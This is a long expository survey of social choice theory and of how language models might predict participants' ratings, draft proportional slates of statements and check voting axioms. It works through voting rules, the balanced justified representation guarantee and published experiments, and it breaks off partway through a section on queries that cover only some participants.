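# Language Models as Tools for Social Choice: Predicting Preferences, Writing Options and Checking Axioms

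## Voting rules, axioms and the places where a language model can enter

Social choice theory studies how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision. It began as a mathematical subject in the eighteenth century, when Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed over which candidate should win an election. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists now work in the field, usually by writing down exactly what a good voting method should do and then proving which methods do it. In recent years, some of them have proposed using language models (AI systems that read and write text) within the decision procedure, where they might guess what people think of a proposal, draft new proposals or vote for someone who is absent. The harm that a wrong guess or a bad draft can do depends on the rest of the procedure.

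### Profiles and voting rules

The participants in a decision are the people whose views should count. The candidates are the options they choose between, such as politicians, budget projects or pieces of text. In the standard model, each participant ranks all the candidates from best to worst, and the full list of these rankings is a profile. A voting rule is a function that takes any profile and returns a winner, a set of winners or a ranking.

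Plurality, the most familiar rule, elects the candidate with the most first places. The Borda rule uses every position in the rankings. With three candidates, each ranking gives 2 points to its first candidate, 1 to its second and 0 to its last, and the highest total wins. Instant-runoff voting, which Grossi (2021) calls single transferable vote in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, works in rounds. Each round removes the candidate with the fewest first places and moves those ballots to their next surviving choice, until one candidate remains.

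The Schulze method starts by comparing candidates in pairs. The strength of the link from x to y is the number of participants who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A path is a chain of these links, and its strength is that of its weakest link. In *The Schulze Method of Voting*, Schulze (2018) defines x as beating y if the strongest path from x to y is stronger than the strongest path from y to x. He proves that this relation has no cycles, so at least one candidate is always unbeaten. By his count, more than 200 organisations, including the Debian software project, used the method in October 2026.

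The paths matter when the majorities form a cycle. Suppose that 8 participants rank a, b, c, another 7 rank b, c, a, and the other 10 rank c, a, b. Then a beats b by 18 to 7, b beats c by 15 to 10, and c beats a by 17 to 8. The strengths of these links are their margins, 11, 5 and 9. Candidate c reaches a directly with strength 9, while a reaches c only through b, with strength 5. Candidate c also reaches b through a with strength 9, while b reaches c directly with strength 5, so c wins.

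### Axioms and witnesses

Even with three participants and two candidates, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible voting rules, because each of the 8 profiles can have any of 3 results (either candidate, or a tie). Most of these rules are absurd, and axioms narrow them down. An axiom is a precisely stated property that a voting rule or an outcome should have. Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) point out in *What's in an axiom?* that an axiom in logic is "obviously true", while one in social choice is "obviously desirable", and that the case for a social choice axiom has to come from philosophy or common sense before any mathematics starts.

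Nine axioms recur in the literature. The last four columns give the standard verdicts on the four rules above.

| Axiom | Requirement | Plurality | Borda | Instant-runoff | Schulze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Exchanging ballots between participants leaves the result as it was | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Neutrality | Renaming the candidates renames the winner and does nothing else | yes | yes | yes | yes |
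| Pareto efficiency | If everyone prefers x to y, y does not win | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | A winner still wins after some participants move it up and change nothing else | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Majority criterion | A candidate that more than half the participants put first wins | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Condorcet criterion | A candidate that beats every other head to head wins | no | no | no | yes |
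| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Whether x comes out above y depends only on how participants rank x against y | no | no | no | no |
| Independence of clones | Adding a near-copy of a candidate, next to it in every ranking, neither helps nor hurts that candidate's side | no | no | yes | yes |
| Participation | Nobody gets a worse result by voting than by staying at home | yes | yes | no | no |

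One example is enough to justify a "no" in this table. If three of five participants rank a, b, c and the other two rank b, c, a, then under Borda a gets 3×2 + 2×0 = 6 points, b gets 3×1 + 2×2 = 7, and c gets 3×0 + 2×1 = 2. So b wins, although a majority ranks a first. A profile that shows a rule violating an axiom is called a witness. This one is a witness against both the majority criterion and the Condorcet criterion, since a also beats each rival 3 to 2 head-to-head.

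Comparing the same election with modified versions of it shows that the voting rule violates two more axioms. Candidate c sits directly below b in all five rankings, which makes it a clone of b. Without c, a wins by 3 points to 2, so b won only because c was running, which violates independence of clones. If c stays in but the two supporters of b rank b, a, c instead, a has 8 points and b has 7. The order of a and b has flipped even though no voter changed their ranking of a relative to b, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

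It isn't clear that b's victory was wrong. Every voter ranks b first or second, while two of the five rank a last. Borda and Condorcet disagreed about similar cases, and *Voting Methods*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds good arguments on both sides. Grossi thinks no axiom is beyond question. Even when a witness proves that a rule lacks a property, the rule may still be a good one.

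Under instant-runoff voting, an option can lose because more participants rank it first. In the 25-participant election above, b has the fewest first places and drops out, and c beats a by 17 to 8. If two of the participants who ranked a, b, c move c from the bottom to the top, a has 6 first places, b has 7 and c has 12. Now a drops out, its six ballots pass to b, and b beats c by 13 to 12. (Grossi gives an example with the same totals.) The rule also violates participation. If those two participants had abstained instead of casting their original ballots, b would have beaten c by 13 to 10, and they prefer b to c.

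Endriss and Schmidtlein define an axiom's dimensionality as the number of profiles needed to show that a rule violates it. One profile is enough for the majority criterion, but neutrality takes two because it constrains how the results for different profiles relate to each other. A "yes" in the table is harder to establish and calls for a proof, because it covers every possible profile. With three candidates, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 profiles for five participants and about 28 billion billion for twenty-five.

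### Two impossibility theorems

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two candidates and an odd number of voters, simple majority is the only rule that always produces a single winner and is anonymous, neutral and monotonic.

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that return a full ranking of three or more candidates. If such a rule satisfies Pareto efficiency and independence of irrelevant alternatives, it is a dictatorship, meaning that it always copies the same participant's ranking, whatever the others think. Every rule in use therefore gives up one of these properties, nearly always independence, as the row of four "no"s suggests.

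The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any voting rule that always returns exactly one winner and under which at least three candidates can win. Unless the rule is a dictatorship, there is some profile in which a participant gets a better result by misreporting their preferences. The Borda election illustrates such misreporting. If two of the three people who favour a pretend to like b least, and rank a, c, b, then b falls to 5 points, c rises to 4, and a wins with 6.

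Neither theorem depends on who or what fills in or counts the ballots, so a language model cannot provide a voting rule that gets around them. It can, however, change how easy it is to find a false ballot that benefits the voter.

### Choosing several candidates at once

Many decisions require choosing several winners. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) studies elections in which each participant marks the candidates they approve of and the rule selects a committee of k candidates. The obvious method, choosing the k candidates with the most approvals, can leave almost half of the voters without a representative. If 51% approve one set of k candidates and 49% approve a completely different set, the larger group gets every seat.

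Their remedy is an axiom, justified representation. With n participants and k seats, a group of at least n/k people is large enough to deserve a seat. If all its members approve some candidate in common, then at least one of them must approve somebody on the committee. A committee like this always exists, and a greedy procedure finds it:

1. Pick the candidate with the most approvals.
2. Set aside everyone who approves that candidate.
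3. Repeat with the people who remain, until the committee is full or nobody remains.

To see why it works, suppose a group of n/k people who agree on some candidate were still unrepresented at the end. That candidate was available in every round with at least n/k unrepresented supporters, so every pick must have covered at least n/k new people. The k picks would then have covered all n participants, including the group, which contradicts the assumption.

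The guarantee is modest, since a united 49% of voters may get only one of ten seats. Extended justified representation, a stronger axiom from the same paper, requires more for larger groups. In any group of at least ℓ·n/k voters who agree on ℓ candidates, some member must approve at least ℓ of the winners. In the 49% example, some member must approve at least four.

These results also apply outside parliaments, for example to Polis, an open-source platform for large online discussions that the Taiwanese government's vTaiwan process runs on. Participants write short comments and agree or disagree with the comments of others, and the platform displays a handful of them. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) observe in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* that choosing this handful is an approval-based committee election with comments as candidates. Polis's list of most-supported comments uses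 the obvious method and has the same 51-to-49 defect. A second procedure on Polis clusters participants by opinion and picks comments typical of each cluster, but it has no formal guarantee.

Voting on comments differs from voting on politicians because hardly anyone reads all the comments. In the Taiwanese discussion of ride-sharing, the average participant voted on 10.57 of the 197 comments, about 5%. Knowing each comment's approval rate is not enough to choose a representative set. Suppose that half the participants approve only comment 1, the other half approve comments 2 and 3, and there is room for two. All three comments have 50% support. Justified representation requires including comment 1, but the votes can't distinguish it from the others unless some participants vote on at least two of the three. Halpern and colleagues prove that, for some committee sizes, if the platform fixes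 in advance which comments to show, the number of participants needed grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments. If the platform instead uses the votes so far to choose what to show each new participant, then for a fixed committee size the number needed grows only slightly faster than the number of comments.

### What fixed lists and ballots leave out

The rules and axioms above assume a fixed list of candidates. Somebody has to write that list, and a compromise left off it cannot win, no matter how many people would have supported it. Ballots also leave out voters' reasons. A participant who ranks a road closure below the status quo may object to the closure itself or only to its hours, and the ranking is the same in both cases. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (2026) attributes this problem to people forming preferences over the features of options, while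 rankings and ratings record only preferences over the options themselves.

Until recently, voting rules made no use of people's written explanations of their views. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) describes a growing family of systems in which participants state their views as free text instead of voting on a fixed set of options. In autumn 2025, a working group at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, studied how to do social choice from text in a principled way. According to the seminar's report, *Societal Impact of Computational Social Choice* (Lackner, Mattei and colleagues), the group first surveyed datasets that contain both texts and votes on those texts, from sources including Polis, parliamentary debates and participatory budgeting. It then sketched a paper on which parts of a collective decision could benefit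 from language models.

*Social Choice with Text*, a position paper by Grandi, Bredereck and colleagues (2026), appeared in the proceedings of the ACM AI Leadership Summit in September 2026. It proposes a research agenda for computational social choice, the branch of social choice that studies voting with the tools of computer science. Grandi and colleagues want to use text-processing algorithms both to design decision mechanisms and to analyse them.

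### Five uses of a language model

The proposals so far come down to five uses, and the definitions above show where each one touches the procedure.

A language model can predict a participant's utility for a statement they never saw, based on what they have written or voted on. A statement is a short text that expresses a position and serves as a candidate, and utility is a number for how well it captures the participant's view. A request for one such number is called a discriminative query. The voting rule does not change, but some entries in the profile are now estimates. On Polis, where coverage is 5%, most entries could be estimates.

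Writing new options changes the list of candidates but not the ballots. The aim may be a slate, a set of statements that together represent the participants, or a single consensus statement acceptable to the whole group. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) set the pattern for slates by first proving what the procedure guarantees if the model answers every query perfectly, then measuring how close real models come to that. The guarantee, balanced justified representation, extends the committee axiom to settings where any possible text is a candidate.

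In the third use, the model is a delegate that states opinions or votes on behalf of a particular person. Before today's language models, Umberto Grandi's *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018) described "voting avatars", software that might learn from a person's past votes and so make very frequent collective decisions practical. *LLM Voting* (2024) is an early study of language models as voters. A delegate goes further than a predictor that fills gaps, because the model produces the entire ballot and the person may never look at it.

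A model can also replace the voting rule. It receives the statements, perhaps with the participants' rankings, and picks a winner. Nobody can prove that it satisfies an axiom, because there is no formula to work from. Even anonymity, which any counting rule satisfies trivially, has to be tested, since a model may answer differently when the same ballots arrive in another order. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) tried six versions of a GPT model as selector, and a conventional voting rule did better than all of them.

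The fifth use is to ask the model whether a rule or a result satisfies a given axiom. The model doesn't need to see any participant's ballot, but a wrong answer could lead a group to adopt a rule based on a false description of it. More rigorous computer tools already do some of this work. Endriss and Schmidtlein note that satisfiability solvers, programs that search for any assignment meeting a set of logical constraints, have settled several open problems in the field, and that proof assistants such as Lean can check existing proofs line by line. A language model's answer has no such guarantee unless it includes evidence that can be checked. The five-participant profile is enough to support a claim that Borda violates the majority criterion, because anyone can add up the points, but a claim that the Schulze method is monotonic needs a proof.

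## Predicting how a participant would rate a new statement

Of the five uses, filling gaps in a profile changes the procedure least, but the result depends on how accurate the predicted ratings are. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish and colleagues needed many predicted ratings because their procedure selects among statements written after the participants filled in the survey.

### From a questionnaire to a number

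Fish and colleagues implemented the discriminative query, a request for one participant's utility for one statement, as a single call to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They had surveyed 100 US residents about abortion. Each resident answered four open questions, summarized their position in three sentences, rated five example statements and explained each rating in writing. The ratings measured how well a statement captured the person's view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The midpoint was "well", which left room to distinguish a statement people broadly accept from one that captures their view in detail.

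The prompt for one query contains, in this order:

1. The open questions and the participant's answers.
2. The statements the participant has already rated, with the ratings and explanations.
3. The new statement, the same rating question and the seven permitted answers.

The instructions describe a text-completion tool that saves people time by guessing their next survey answer, so the task is to predict the participant's rating rather than judge the statement. The participant's past ratings also show how they use the scale, which matters because some people hardly ever give a 6.

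A language model writes in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Here the answer is a single digit, so the model's output includes a probability for each of the seven ratings. Fish and colleagues multiply each rating by its probability and add the results to get the expected value. Suppose the model puts 20% on a 3, 50% on a 4 and 30% on a 5 for Ana, and 10%, 50% and 40% on the same ratings for Ben. The most likely rating is 4 for both, but the expected value is 4.1 for Ana and 4.3 for Ben.

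The decimals in the expected values prevent most ties when the slate procedure matches each statement to the participants who like it most. With 100 participants and five statements, the procedure picks 20 people for each statement. With whole-number ratings, if 35 people shared a top predicted rating of 5, an arbitrary tie-break would decide which 20 got the statement.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether the decimals in expected values are informative or just noise. They used a different task, in which models score two AI-written answers and the better score should go to the answer people preferred. On a nine-point scale, the most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Within those ties, the expected values favoured the answer people preferred 72% of the time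 for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B, where chance would give 50%.

Wang and colleagues also found that asking for an explanation before the score usually reduced accuracy when they used expected values. After writing its reasons, a model tends to put nearly all its probability on one number. Replacing GPT-4o with a newer model that reasons by default could therefore bring back tied scores.

### The test on abortion opinions

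To validate the query, Fish and colleagues hid one of a participant's five ratings, left the other four in the prompt and had GPT-4o predict the hidden one. Doing this for every participant and statement gave 500 predictions. The mean absolute error was 0.93, or nearly one label on the seven-point scale.

The more relevant figure is 86.7%, the share of prediction pairs that the query put in the right order. Fish and colleagues included only pairs whose true ratings differed and counted tied predictions as half right. The query rarely got the order wrong when the true ratings were more than one step apart.

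Order matters more because the slate procedure only checks which of two ratings is higher. If the model placed every rating exactly one point too low, the mean error would be 1, slightly worse than the measured figure, but the procedure would still choose the same statements and match them to the same people. Much smaller errors could change the outcome if they raised some participants' ratings and lowered others'.

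The numbers attached to the labels still matter a little, because the query averages them. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 100% to Ana giving a 4, and 50% each to Ben giving a 1 or a 6. Ana ranks first, with an average of 4 to Ben's 3.5. If the survey had used the squares of these numbers, Ben would rank first, with an average of 18.5 to Ana's 16.

The query does seem to pick up what each person thinks, although a model could get many pairs right without any information about individuals, by learning which statements most Americans prefer or which participants rate everything highly. Fish and colleagues therefore looked separately at pairs involving the same statement, where popularity doesn't help, and found 83.3% in the right order. For pairs involving the same participant, where it doesn't help to know how generously someone rates statements in general, 87.4% were in the right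 order. A model that added a statement's popularity to a participant's generosity could in principle do better than chance on both checks, but it would struggle with abortion, because people who rate a pro-choice statement highly tend to rate a pro-life one low.

The test was fairly easy in other ways. Participants wrote between 124 and 1,324 words and took a median of 26 minutes, far more than most consultations get from each person. Two of the five statements were so similar that their ratings had a correlation of 0.88. When one was hidden, the prompt still included the participant's rating of the other, which was a very good clue. Many people also settled their views on abortion long ago, so ratings of statements about a local zoning plan would probably be harder to predict.

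One bias showed up in later work. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, observed that language models rate short, generic statements too favourably. Hardly anyone disagrees with such a statement, but it captures little of what they think. Their revised query asks for two scores from 1 to 6. Agreement measures how far the participant would accept what the statement contains, and specificity measures how much of the participant's own detail appears in it. The utility is then

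agreement − c × (6 − specificity) / 5,

where c sets the penalty for vagueness and equals 1 in their experiments. A bland statement with agreement 6 and specificity 1 gets 5 points. A detailed one with agreement 5.5 and specificity 5 gets 5.3 and overtakes it.

### Predicting from votes or demographics

Most platforms don't get half an hour of each participant's time. On Polis, most people in a large conversation vote on fewer than 100 comments. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, gave a language model a participant's past votes and asked it to predict whether that person would agree with another comment. Their experiments mainly used a 2018 conversation in which about 2,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, discussed how to improve their town.

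The model's probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that when it gave a 90% chance of agreement, participants agreed about 90% of the time. It was also at least 90% confident in most cases, so it was right more than 70% of the time overall, even if its other predictions were no better than chance. Calibration alone doesn't show that a model can tell participants apart. If 95% of residents want better traffic lights, a model that predicts 95% for everybody is perfectly calibrated. For the abortion survey, the check on pairs involving the same statement rules out the possibility that the model was only predicting the average in this way.

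Small and colleagues warn that predictions may misrepresent people whose opinions don't fit the usual ideological combinations. The model could be wrong about them in the same direction every time, so adding more such people would not cancel the error. They suggest publishing the real and predicted tallies side by side, or using only confident predictions. The second option may leave out the people with unusual opinions.

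A model can also predict from demographics, which give it even less information. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports a 2024 study by Gudiño-Rosero, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) six language models on data from half of the volunteers. Each training example paired a volunteer's age, sex, education, location and political orientation with one of their choices. The models then predicted the choices of the other half.

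Llama 2 got 76.7% of its predictions right, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B about 70%. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the models could beat a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing voters always pick Lula's proposals and right-wing voters always pick Bolsonaro's. The models did so in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also got 65% to 77% right when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction.

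This is weaker evidence about individuals than the abortion test. Two volunteers with the same demographic profile get the same prediction, however different their opinions are. The volunteers in both halves also chose from the same 67 policies, so the models could have learned which policies were popular, information the bundle rule cannot use.

All six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives and centrists, and graduates more accurately than people without a degree, even after the researchers balanced the groups in the training data. The order of the options also affected the predictions. When the researchers swapped the two policies, some models kept the same choice less than 70% of the time.

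The predictions were still useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. Policy scores from a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained only around 30% of the variation in the full group's scores. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75%. The gains were larger when GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted further choices for people whose earlier choices it had been given. Gudiño-Rosero attributes this to using each person's own preferences as well as their demographics.

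### Close in meaning, far apart in support

With 1,000 participants and 1,000 statements, querying a language model about every pair takes a million calls. Text embeddings require much less computation because the embedding model processes each text only once. It turns the text into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, and places texts with similar meanings near each other. The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two points lie in the same direction from the origin. However, people may not support the statements closest to what they wrote themselves.

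Blair and colleagues show how this goes wrong with one example, a text arguing that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" reverses the position, but a standard model still gives the two texts a similarity of 0.87. It gives the original and a differently worded text in favour of secular laws only 0.82. The reversed text scores higher because it has the same topic, style and nearly all the same words as the original, even though the original's writer would reject it.

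The mathematics is short. Let a be the participant's own text, p a statement they prefer and n one they like less. Split each embedding into a part S that carries stance and values and a part T that carries everything else, such as wording and style. If all embeddings have length 1, the difference in cosine similarity is

cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = a_S · (p_S − n_S) + a_T · (p_T − n_T).

Cosine similarity gives both terms the same weight, although only the first concerns preference. In ordinary discussions the second term often supports the correct prediction too, because people who share a position tend to share its vocabulary. An embedding can then predict votes fairly well by detecting shared vocabulary rather than shared preferences.

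To separate stance from wording, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite participants' texts, once with the same stance in new words and once with the opposite stance in nearly the same words. This gave 875 test cases. They also retrained the embedding models on synthetic cases of the same kind, where relying on wording gave the wrong answer. A second method left the embedding model unchanged and used votes on the topic to learn which directions in the embedding space reflect preference. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each method put the preferred statement closer. The real discussions are 11 datasets from Polis, Remesh (a similar platform) and the *Generative Social Choice* surveys.

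| Method | Real discussions | Rewritten texts |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-large, unmodified | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| BGE-large, retrained | 61.1% | 32.8% |
| Sentence-T5-XL, unmodified | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| Sentence-T5-XL, retrained | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| Sentence-T5-XL, adjusted with votes on the topic | 77.6% | 81.1% |

Random guessing would score 50% in either column, so wording systematically leads unmodified BGE-large to wrong predictions. Retraining raises its score much more on the rewritten texts than on real discussions, where the gain is small because wording and stance rarely conflict so sharply. Votes on the topic itself help more, and about 50 labelled comparisons are enough to outperform the retrained model.

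The retrained model scored 81.8% and 76.4% on the two abortion surveys. GPT-4o scored higher, at 87.4% for pairs involving the same participant, but it also had four past ratings to work from. The embedding may be good enough for sorting thousands of comments.

### Better models, or more information?

GPT-4o is more than two years old, and current models are far stronger, but published tests still use older models. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to predict support for three employment policies from 45-minute voice interviews. The predictions matched people's initial positions 82% of the time on average. That accuracy is less impressive if most people held the same position. For example, if 75% opposed a $30 minimum wage, guessing "oppose" for everyone would be right 75% of the time.

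The same problem affects average error. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, found that many models with low average error mostly gave answers close to the population's typical answers or to their own defaults. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits. A newer model with an error below 0.93 would therefore not necessarily be better at distinguishing between individuals.

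Prediction accuracy may be limited more by what participants have told the system than by the model's ability. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model predicted how chief financial officers would answer a business survey. It did best when it had their answers to earlier surveys, and its predictions for first-time respondents were weak. A stronger model may draw better inferences from a long record, but it can't infer a newcomer's opinion if they have given no hint of it. It is less clear how to present a participant's record to the model. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) cites conflicting earlier results, in which summarising interviews barely reduced accuracy but a summary of survey answers did worse than the full record.

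### Preferences that people form by talking

All of these tests assume that the participant already has a preference for the model to find. Many theorists of deliberative democracy would dispute this, because they think people often work out what they want by hearing reasons and having to answer them, so there may be no settled preference before the discussion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* raises a related concern that platforms where people vote on separate statements may miss the reasoning that agreement depends on.

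Some evidence suggests that views move this easily. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 Americans took part in an experiment on discussing policy questions with a language model. Conversations lasted about ten minutes, and participants' positions afterwards differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.94 points on one set of questions and 1.30 on another, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of this difference is probably noise, since people rarely answer the same question identically twice. Just answering questions may also have an effect. Participants whom Fulay and colleagues interviewed reported learning more about the topics, although the interviewer only asked for their views.

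In the same experiment, some participants explored other people's profiles and could listen to recordings of their experiences. They trusted the decision more and said they understood others better, but their support for the policies did not measurably change.

The best reply is to accept that preferences change and treat each prediction as provisional. An ordinary ballot also records what someone thinks on one day. After a discussion, participants can write new answers and the model can predict again. The objection is much stronger when a prediction replaces reading the statement, because people can't be persuaded by a proposal they never see. Small and colleagues warn that it would be catastrophic for deliberation if simulations replaced whole groups of people, and they want vote prediction only to amplify participants' voices. Blair and colleagues reject using preference embeddings as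 the basis for binding decisions.

In practice, this means letting people check the result. Fulay and colleagues showed participants their own predicted position next to a button for disputing it. For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues propose that participants vote on the finished slate alongside statements written by other participants, and that the slate be adopted only if the vote shows that no large group was ignored. This would catch many bad predictions, but it would not catch a machine-written compromise that the model discarded because it predicted little support, even if a discussion would have won people over.

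## Choosing a proportional slate when the model answers perfectly

Predicted ratings make it possible to compare existing statements, but the statement that would suit a group best may not exist yet. *Generative Social Choice* therefore adds requests for new statements and combines them with predicted ratings to build a slate. Mathematicians can prove very little about what a language model will write, so Fish and colleagues prove their guarantee for an oracle, an imaginary device that answers a few precisely defined queries without error, and separately measure how close a real model comes to it.

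Theorems about a perfect oracle don't go out of date when somebody releases a new model, and better models bring practice closer to them. The price is that the guarantee is conditional. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes this as the only method so far with verifiable guarantees of representation, while *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) objects that it prompts a model to maximise an objective and then assumes that the response really does so. Both are right, since the proof assumes correct answers. (Boehmer and colleagues later proved a version for answers with bounded errors.)

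### Asking for the best statement

Let uᵢ(α) be the utility of statement α for participant i, the number that a discriminative query returns. A generative query takes a set S of participants and a whole number r, and returns

GEN(S, r) = argmax_α max₍ᵣ₎ { uᵢ(α) : i ∈ S }.

Here max₍ᵣ₎ is the r-th largest number in a list, and argmax_α is the statement that maximizes this number. If several statements tie, the oracle may return any of them.

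Suppose six participants would give these ratings, from 0 to 6, to the only three statements anyone could write:

| Statement | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With r = 6, the query compares the lowest ratings of A, B and C (0, 1 and 4) and returns C. With r = 3, it compares the third-highest ratings (5, 3 and 4) and returns A. With r = 1, A and B tie because each gets a 6 from one participant. A large r therefore produces a text that is broadly acceptable to the whole set, while a small r produces one that fits a few people closely.

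In a real consultation, the search covers every well-formed text on the topic, so no computer can carry it out exactly. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* uses a much weaker generative query, which only draws a random statement from an unknown distribution, such as a model's responses to a fixed prompt. A real model can answer that query perfectly, but the resulting guarantee depends on what the model tends to write.

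### Balanced justified representation

The guarantee that Fish and colleagues aim for is balanced justified representation, or BJR. With n participants and k places, a slate W satisfies BJR if there is a function ω that matches every participant to one statement in W, and two conditions hold. Each statement gets n/k participants, rounded up or down if n/k is not a whole number. And no group S, statement α and threshold θ exist for which all of the following are true:

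- |S| ≥ n/k
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for every i in S
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S

If a group is large enough to deserve a statement, and some text α would give all its members a utility of at least θ, then at least one member must already have a statement that gives them at least θ. The text α can be anything, including something that no participant or model has written.

Ordinary justified representation, the committee axiom that BJR strengthens, uses approvals instead of ratings and does not match participants to statements. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, point out that, as a result, two very popular opinions may be enough to satisfy the axiom on a slate of seven, and the other five can then be any opinions at all. Under BJR, a popular statement can represent only a seventh of the participants, so the rest of its supporters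 still have a claim on the remaining places.

Each participant has a claim to one statement that captures their whole view. Extended justified representation instead counts how many of the winning statements a person approves. With free text, this would favour vague, inoffensive statements, because many people can approve many of them. In an early version of their paper, Fish and colleagues aimed for extended justified representation and got slates with many near-identical statements, even though they had prompted the model to avoid repetition.

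BJR is neither stronger nor weaker than these other axioms, and it can look lenient. Suppose a slate has four places for six participants, three of whom like the same two statements. A slate that leaves out both can still satisfy BJR if it includes a third statement that two of the three like. Half the participants then get only one statement out of four, but BJR allows this because only one of them is dissatisfied and a group needs two members to object.

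Without the common threshold θ, the rule would forbid any case in which a large enough group would all prefer some other statement. Fish and colleagues show that sometimes no slate could meet this demand. Suppose Ana rates statements x, y and z 3, 2 and 1, Ben rates them 1, 3 and 2, and Cleo rates them 2, 1 and 3. Three other people rate three other statements in the same pattern, and each trio rates the other's statements 0. With three places for six people, any two people are a large enough group, and one trio gets at most one of its own statements. If that statement is x, Ben and Cleo both prefer z. If it is z, Ana and Ben both prefer y, and if it is y, Ana and Cleo both prefer x. BJR allows x because Cleo already rates it 2, and there is no statement that she and Ben both rate above 2.

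### The procedure and its proof

Process 1, the procedure that achieves BJR, builds the slate one statement at a time:

1. Put all n participants in a set S of people who are still waiting for a statement, and start with an empty slate.
2. Run the generative query GEN(S, n/k), with n/k rounded up, and add the result to the slate.
3. Run a discriminative query on this statement for everyone in S, and match the n/k people with the highest utilities to it.
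4. Remove those people from S and return to step 2, until the slate has k statements.

If n/k is not a whole number, the early rounds each remove one more person than the later ones. With 100 participants and seven statements, the first two rounds remove 15 people each and the other five remove 14 each. With five statements, the process takes five generative queries and at most 100 + 80 + 60 + 40 + 20 = 300 discriminative ones.

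For the six participants above and a slate of two, n/k is 3. The first query compares each statement's third-highest rating and returns A, and the process matches A to P1, P2 and P3. The lowest ratings among the other three participants are 0 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C, so the second query returns C. The participants' ratings of the statements matched to them are 6, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4.

Checking BJR means looking for three people who could all do better with the same text. P4 and P5 would prefer B, which they rate 5 and 6, but no third person would join them, because P1, P2 and P3 dislike B and P6 rates it 3, below C. Nobody would do better with A or C, so the slate satisfies BJR.

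Statement C has the highest minimum rating, so a process looking for one text that nobody dislikes would choose it and give everyone a 4. A slate with C in both places would violate BJR, because P1, P2 and P3 all rate A at least 5. The slate of A and B satisfies BJR and has a higher total than A and C, 30 points against 28. Process 1 doesn't choose A and B because each round goes by the rating of the least satisfied member of the group it is about to match, and P6 would have only a 3.

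The example also depends on a 4 from one person meaning the same as a 4 from another. Suppose P6 scores more generously and gives every statement two more points, so that A gets 2, B gets 5 and C gets 6. A and B now tie in the first round, and whichever is chosen first, the other is chosen second. C therefore loses its place on the slate, even though P6's opinions haven't changed and C is still their favourite.

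The proof that Process 1 always works starts by matching each person to the statement added in the round that removed them. Suppose a group of at least n/k people all rate some text at θ or more. The process eventually removes everyone, so there is a first round that removes a member of this group. At the start of that round, the whole group is still in S, so the text has at least n/k ratings of θ or more from people in S. The oracle returns the statement with the highest n/k-th rating, so that statement also has at least n/k ratings of θ or more. The people removed are its strongest supporters, so all of them, including the group's member, rate it at least θ. The group therefore has no valid objection. Fish and colleagues adapted this argument from the proof for the greedy committee procedure. It holds even when there are infinitely many possible statements.

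### When a query covers only some of the participants

Process 1 runs its first generative query on all the participants at once. The prompt would have to describe every participant, and each description can easily take hundreds of tokens. The basic version of GPT-4 in 2023 could handle about 8,000 tokens. Models now accept much longer prompts, but a national consultation could still exceed the limit, so it matters what happens when each query covers only t people.

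If t is too small, no procedure can guarantee BJR, however many queries it makes. Fish and colleagues prove this for t = (n/k)(1 − 1/k), which is 16 for 100 participants and five statements. Imagine one statement that all 100 people approve and, for every group of up to 16 people, a private statement that only they approve. When a query covers 16 people, even a perfect oracle may return their private statement, since it satisfies them completely. Five private statements satisfy at most 80 people. That leaves at least 20 who all approve the popular statement, which the process never found, and 20 people are enough to deserve it.

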